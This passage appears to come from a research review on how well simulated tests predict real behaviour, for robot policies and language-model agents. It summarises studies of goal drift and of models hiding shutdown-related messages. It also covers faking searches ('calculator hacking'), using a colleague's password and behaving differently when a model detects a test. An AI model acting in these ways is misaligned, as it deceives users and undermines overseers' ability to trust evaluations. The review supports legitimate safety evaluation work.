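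The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates would be 1 even if every policy succeeded exactly half as often in reality as in simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that this correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and does not directly measure whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

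Many roboticists therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which penalises a wrong order by how much it matters:

MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ { |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator orders policies i and j wrongly, otherwise 0 }

Here n is the number of policies and Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time. If a simulator swaps only the top two, its MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 = 0.03. If it instead ranks the best policy last, its MMRV is (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.35.

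Recent simulators do well on these measures. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated results with results from 752 real object-picking tasks. *WorldComposer* (2026) tests four kinds of policy on three tasks at several levels of difficulty. *X2Real* (2026) tests a single policy on many tasks, so its correlation shows whether the simulator distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones, not whether it distinguishes good policies from bad ones.

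| Simulator | What it compares | Correlation of simulated and real success |
|---|---|---|
| *MolmoSpaces* | Policies, on picking up objects | 0.96 |
| *WorldComposer* | Policies and levels of difficulty | 0.91 |
| *X2Real* | General manipulation tasks | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | All tasks | 0.74 |

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) is the most relevant study for new environments. Its simulator is a video model that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the movements a policy commands. The policy then responds to the predicted images. The team edited the starting images, as in RoboART, but then let each policy act for eight seconds while people judged from the video whether it had succeeded. The team checked these results against more than 1,600 real trials, with eight versions of a policy and five tasks.

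For the strongest version, the team compared four changes: a small distracting toy, a large one, a new background, and a new object to pick up. The simulator predicted that the toys would matter least and the new object most, and the real trials largely matched this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. If that correlation covers only the four changes, it is weak evidence on its own, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 about 7% of the time. The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones, so they are better for ranking the changes than for forecasting how often the robot will fail.

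### What a success rate leaves out

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that such agreement holds only for the policies and measures tested, not for single episodes or new families of policies. Even when a simulation predicts the success rate correctly, the policy can behave differently in simulation than in reality. In one *X2Real* task, putting a spoon into a bowl, the policy succeeded 100% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation, but it completed the task differently in each.

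A robot can also complete its task in a harmful way. When the Gemini Robotics Team looked for unsafe behaviour in their video simulator, a robot told to close a laptop did so with a pair of scissors still on it. The team reproduced this with real props. Someone who scored only whether the laptop was shut would have counted the run as a success.

A success rate measures only performance on the intended goal, so it cannot distinguish a capability failure from pursuit of the wrong goal. None of RoboART's twelve conditions was designed to show which of two goals a policy had learned. The correlations it reports therefore show that embedding distance can predict a drop in success, but they are little evidence about whether it can predict a change of goal.

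The video study came closer, apparently by accident. To test a new object, the team added it to a scene alongside the familiar objects and changed the instruction. Like distinguishing levels, these scenes could reveal whether a robot preferred familiar objects. In one, the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, but the robot reached for a banana.

This looks like goal misgeneralization, although the robot may not have known which object was the pink brush. It would count under Shah and colleagues' definition if a little extra training fixed it. The Gemini Robotics Team report that such mistakes made up a significant portion of the simulated failures with new objects. They do not give a count or compare how often the robot chose the familiar object in simulation and in reality.

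## Observations of language-model agents in tests and in use

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it run commands, search the web or send messages. Such agents are used much more widely than robot arms, and their developers hold records of millions of conversations. But nobody can compute the distances used in the earlier proofs for these agents, because the necessary inputs are missing.

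Total variation, bisimulation and principal angles all require a transition law. A language-model agent's state is the whole text so far, and its next state depends on what a user types or a website returns. Nobody can write down the probabilities of those inputs. Counting how often each one occurs doesn't help, because a 100-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms, so almost no state recurs. A density ratio requires the training distribution, but developers publish little about what their models learned from. Bisimulation and STARC require a reward, but users state their goals in words, and training combines many signals.

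No published study appears to compute a formal distance between environments for a language-model agent. Researchers use substitutes such as the length of the agent's history, a list of the features that changed, or how easily a model can tell a test from real use.

### Long histories and competing goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. In their simulation, a model manages a fund's investments with a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, set in its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives at the start). It then receives emails and news articles containing arguments for a competing goal, such as profit, but no order to switch. In another version, the model's instructions are to pursue profit until it reaches a target and then return to cutting emissions. The experimenters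 varied the length of this profit phase, up to 64 trading quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

One drift score compares what the agent buys with and without pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit the assigned goal in a run without pressure, and 60% in a run with pressure, its drift is 0.2. A second score measures the agent's failure to sell the profitable but polluting stocks after the profit phase.

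The experiment covered four models, with 20 random seeds each. Under pressure, with a prompt that only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced drift. Longer profit phases increased it, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs.

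The distance here is the length of the profit phase, which the experimenters set in advance. Length itself explains little of the drift, which was mostly much lower when they replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. Arike and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their own history, though most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The random strings also make it harder to tell a change of goal from a loss of capability, because an agent that copies them can't operate the trading tools and so gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

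In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that the original pressure caused almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The two tests had the same environment, goal and number of past quarters, and differed only in the record of earlier choices.

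Some of the other models identified the right goal but pursued it badly. After a switch of goals, for example, they invested new money correctly but didn't sell their old stocks. This looks more like a capability failure than a change of goal. A simpler test also predicted drift poorly. Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following the system prompt, yet it drifted more easily than models that did much worse on this test.

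In both studies, the goal comes from the prompt, so the results show whether a model keeps to an instruction. This is different from whether a goal it learned in training still holds.

### Changing one feature at a time

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of a situation independently. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. They collected 628,653 responses from 23 models and fitted

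log-odds of misbehaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where each F is a feature and each c is its fitted effect. Doubling the odds takes a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

Stating a goal in the system prompt, or creating a conflict between the model's goal and the humans', had some of the largest effects. In 92% of the combinations of model and scenario where either change had a clear effect, it raised misbehaviour, as the researchers had expected. Adding a lot of irrelevant material raised misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. A distance measure that counted changed words would therefore have given the most weight to a change with no consistent effect.

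Adding up the fitted effects could give a measure of distance, but the weights come from the behaviour that the distance is supposed to predict, as in the regression on the maze-solving mouse. The researchers preregistered their questions and analysis but did not preregister a forecast for new scenarios. They also adjusted the scenarios until misbehaviour appeared, so the rates of misbehaviour may not apply to ordinary use.

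The outcome measured here is misbehaviour rather than low performance, but this misbehaviour is only weak evidence of a wrong goal. The models misbehaved about as often whether or not it would achieve anything, which is evidence against their strongly pursuing outcomes. In one scenario, failing to send an email that the user had requested counted as misbehaviour. Recent Claude models did this almost only when goals conflicted, often because they had stopped to ask the user for clarification.

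### Forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI has tried to forecast misbehaviour in real use before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although the method included a correction they had made after the release.

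Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecast of no change should also correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in only 11 of 20 categories. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 categories. In the categories where both methods apply, it predicted the direction of changes that large correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

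Williams and colleagues then ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and from its predecessor's to separate two sources of forecast error. The difference between the two results reflects a change in users' conversations, and any remaining difference from the actual rate reflects flaws in the simulation. This comes closer than the other studies to isolating the effect of a change in environment. The change in conversations alone would have put no forecast off by more than a factor of about 2.5, and the largest errors came from the simulation.

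The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Of the misbehaviours the paper describes, this one most resembles pursuit of a proxy goal, since the model appears to do research without doing any. But the grader only labels the behaviour, so it does not show what goal the model was pursuing.

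The researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, in place of recent traffic. As one would expect, the average forecast was worse with the older data, off by a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75. But two sources of data are too few to test whether a measure of distance predicts forecast error.

### Realism scores and behaviour

A developer who has only recordings can measure how easily a classifier tells one environment from another, as in domain adaptation. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the classifier. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. These rates give an estimated H-divergence of about 1.9, out of a maximum of 2. Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones, with at most 14% labelled as tests.

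Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use a related score, the realism win rate. A judge model is given one transcript from a test and one from real use, and must pick out the test. The win rate is how often it picks wrongly, so 50% means the judge does no better than chance.

A short calculation shows what such a score could guarantee. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of real sessions and 10% of tests. A judge who looked only at the misbehaviour, and guessed when it gave no clue, would pick out the test 60% of the time. The win rate against an ideal judge is therefore at most 40%. In general,

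difference in misbehaviour rates ≤ 1 − 2 · (win rate against an ideal judge)

Kissane and colleagues raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by using real system prompts, tools and code in their tests. With an ideal judge, the largest possible difference would fall from 91 percentage points to 34. Real judges miss clues, so the true limit could be higher.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks about as often in the more realistic tests as in the less realistic ones, but there were only 50 tests for each condition. Kissane and colleagues also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure which situation it is in, and a moderate gain in realism would not reveal this.

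*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed effects. In its tests, one model played the user and the computer system, while another was the target. A copy of the target criticised each of the first model's moves and chose the most realistic version. Each target went through up to 149 scenarios.

| Target model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
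|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The process that made the scenarios more realistic also changed what happened in them, so realism alone does not explain these results. Blunt harmful requests became subtler, and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. In the earlier versions, GPT-5.5 took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found wrongdoing and could not reach anyone. The realistic versions usually gave it someone to contact, so it raised the problem internally.

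Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, kept realism almost constant. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a model continue each one towards one of three temptations. In one, the agent's password fails and a colleague's valid password is in a nearby file. They ran 900 tests across three target models. In a sample of 90, the win rate for realism was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for tests built from scratch.

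The win rate barely differed among the three temptations, but agents gave in between 1% and 94% of the time, depending on the temptation and the model. A realism score therefore can't show which situations are dangerous. It is meant to show whether a test is a fair sample of real use, and even that is uncertain here. Agents in real sessions presumably seldom find a colleague's password next to a failed login, and a judge who knew how rare this is could have used it to spot the tests. Lim and Neo also distinguish this overeagerness from pursuing a different goal, because the agents overstepped while trying to do what the user wanted.

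### When a few words matter more than the task

In the maze, repainting the walls raised the divergence although it was irrelevant to the cheese. For a language model, a similarly superficial detail may affect behaviour if it suggests that the situation is a test. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, which covers 32,170 responses, reports what happened when the system prompt told a model that safety researchers would review its answer. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely. Any measure of the distance between the prompts with and without this statement would be the same for both models, so it could not have predicted that their refusal rates would move in opposite directions.

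Neither model mentioned the test in its reasoning on the prompts used for this comparison. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open-weight models. A simple classifier using each model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real chats, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards does not reveal whether it recognised the test while working on the original task.

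Models also don't always behave differently when they recognise a test. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites experiments in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted sentences about being tested into models' reasoning, or removed them, and found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%. Other researchers have altered models' internal activity directly. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports significant effects on safety behaviour that differed between models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to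 take misaligned actions in some cases.

A model might recognise a test because the environment is artificial or because the task is unusual. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate these two reasons in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They rebuilt everyday coding tasks inside their test software and asked three Claude models to distinguish the resulting transcripts from real sessions. The best model was right only 62% of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models found the transcripts more test-like than real ones. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, so they could not check whether realism affected how often models sabotage.

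Some researchers argue that suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate a test, because the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. Kissane and colleagues found some support for this when Sonnet 4.5 judged real conversations containing harmful requests to be less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. But the argument works only if the test and the real situation involve the same task, and developers often test for situations their models have not yet faced.
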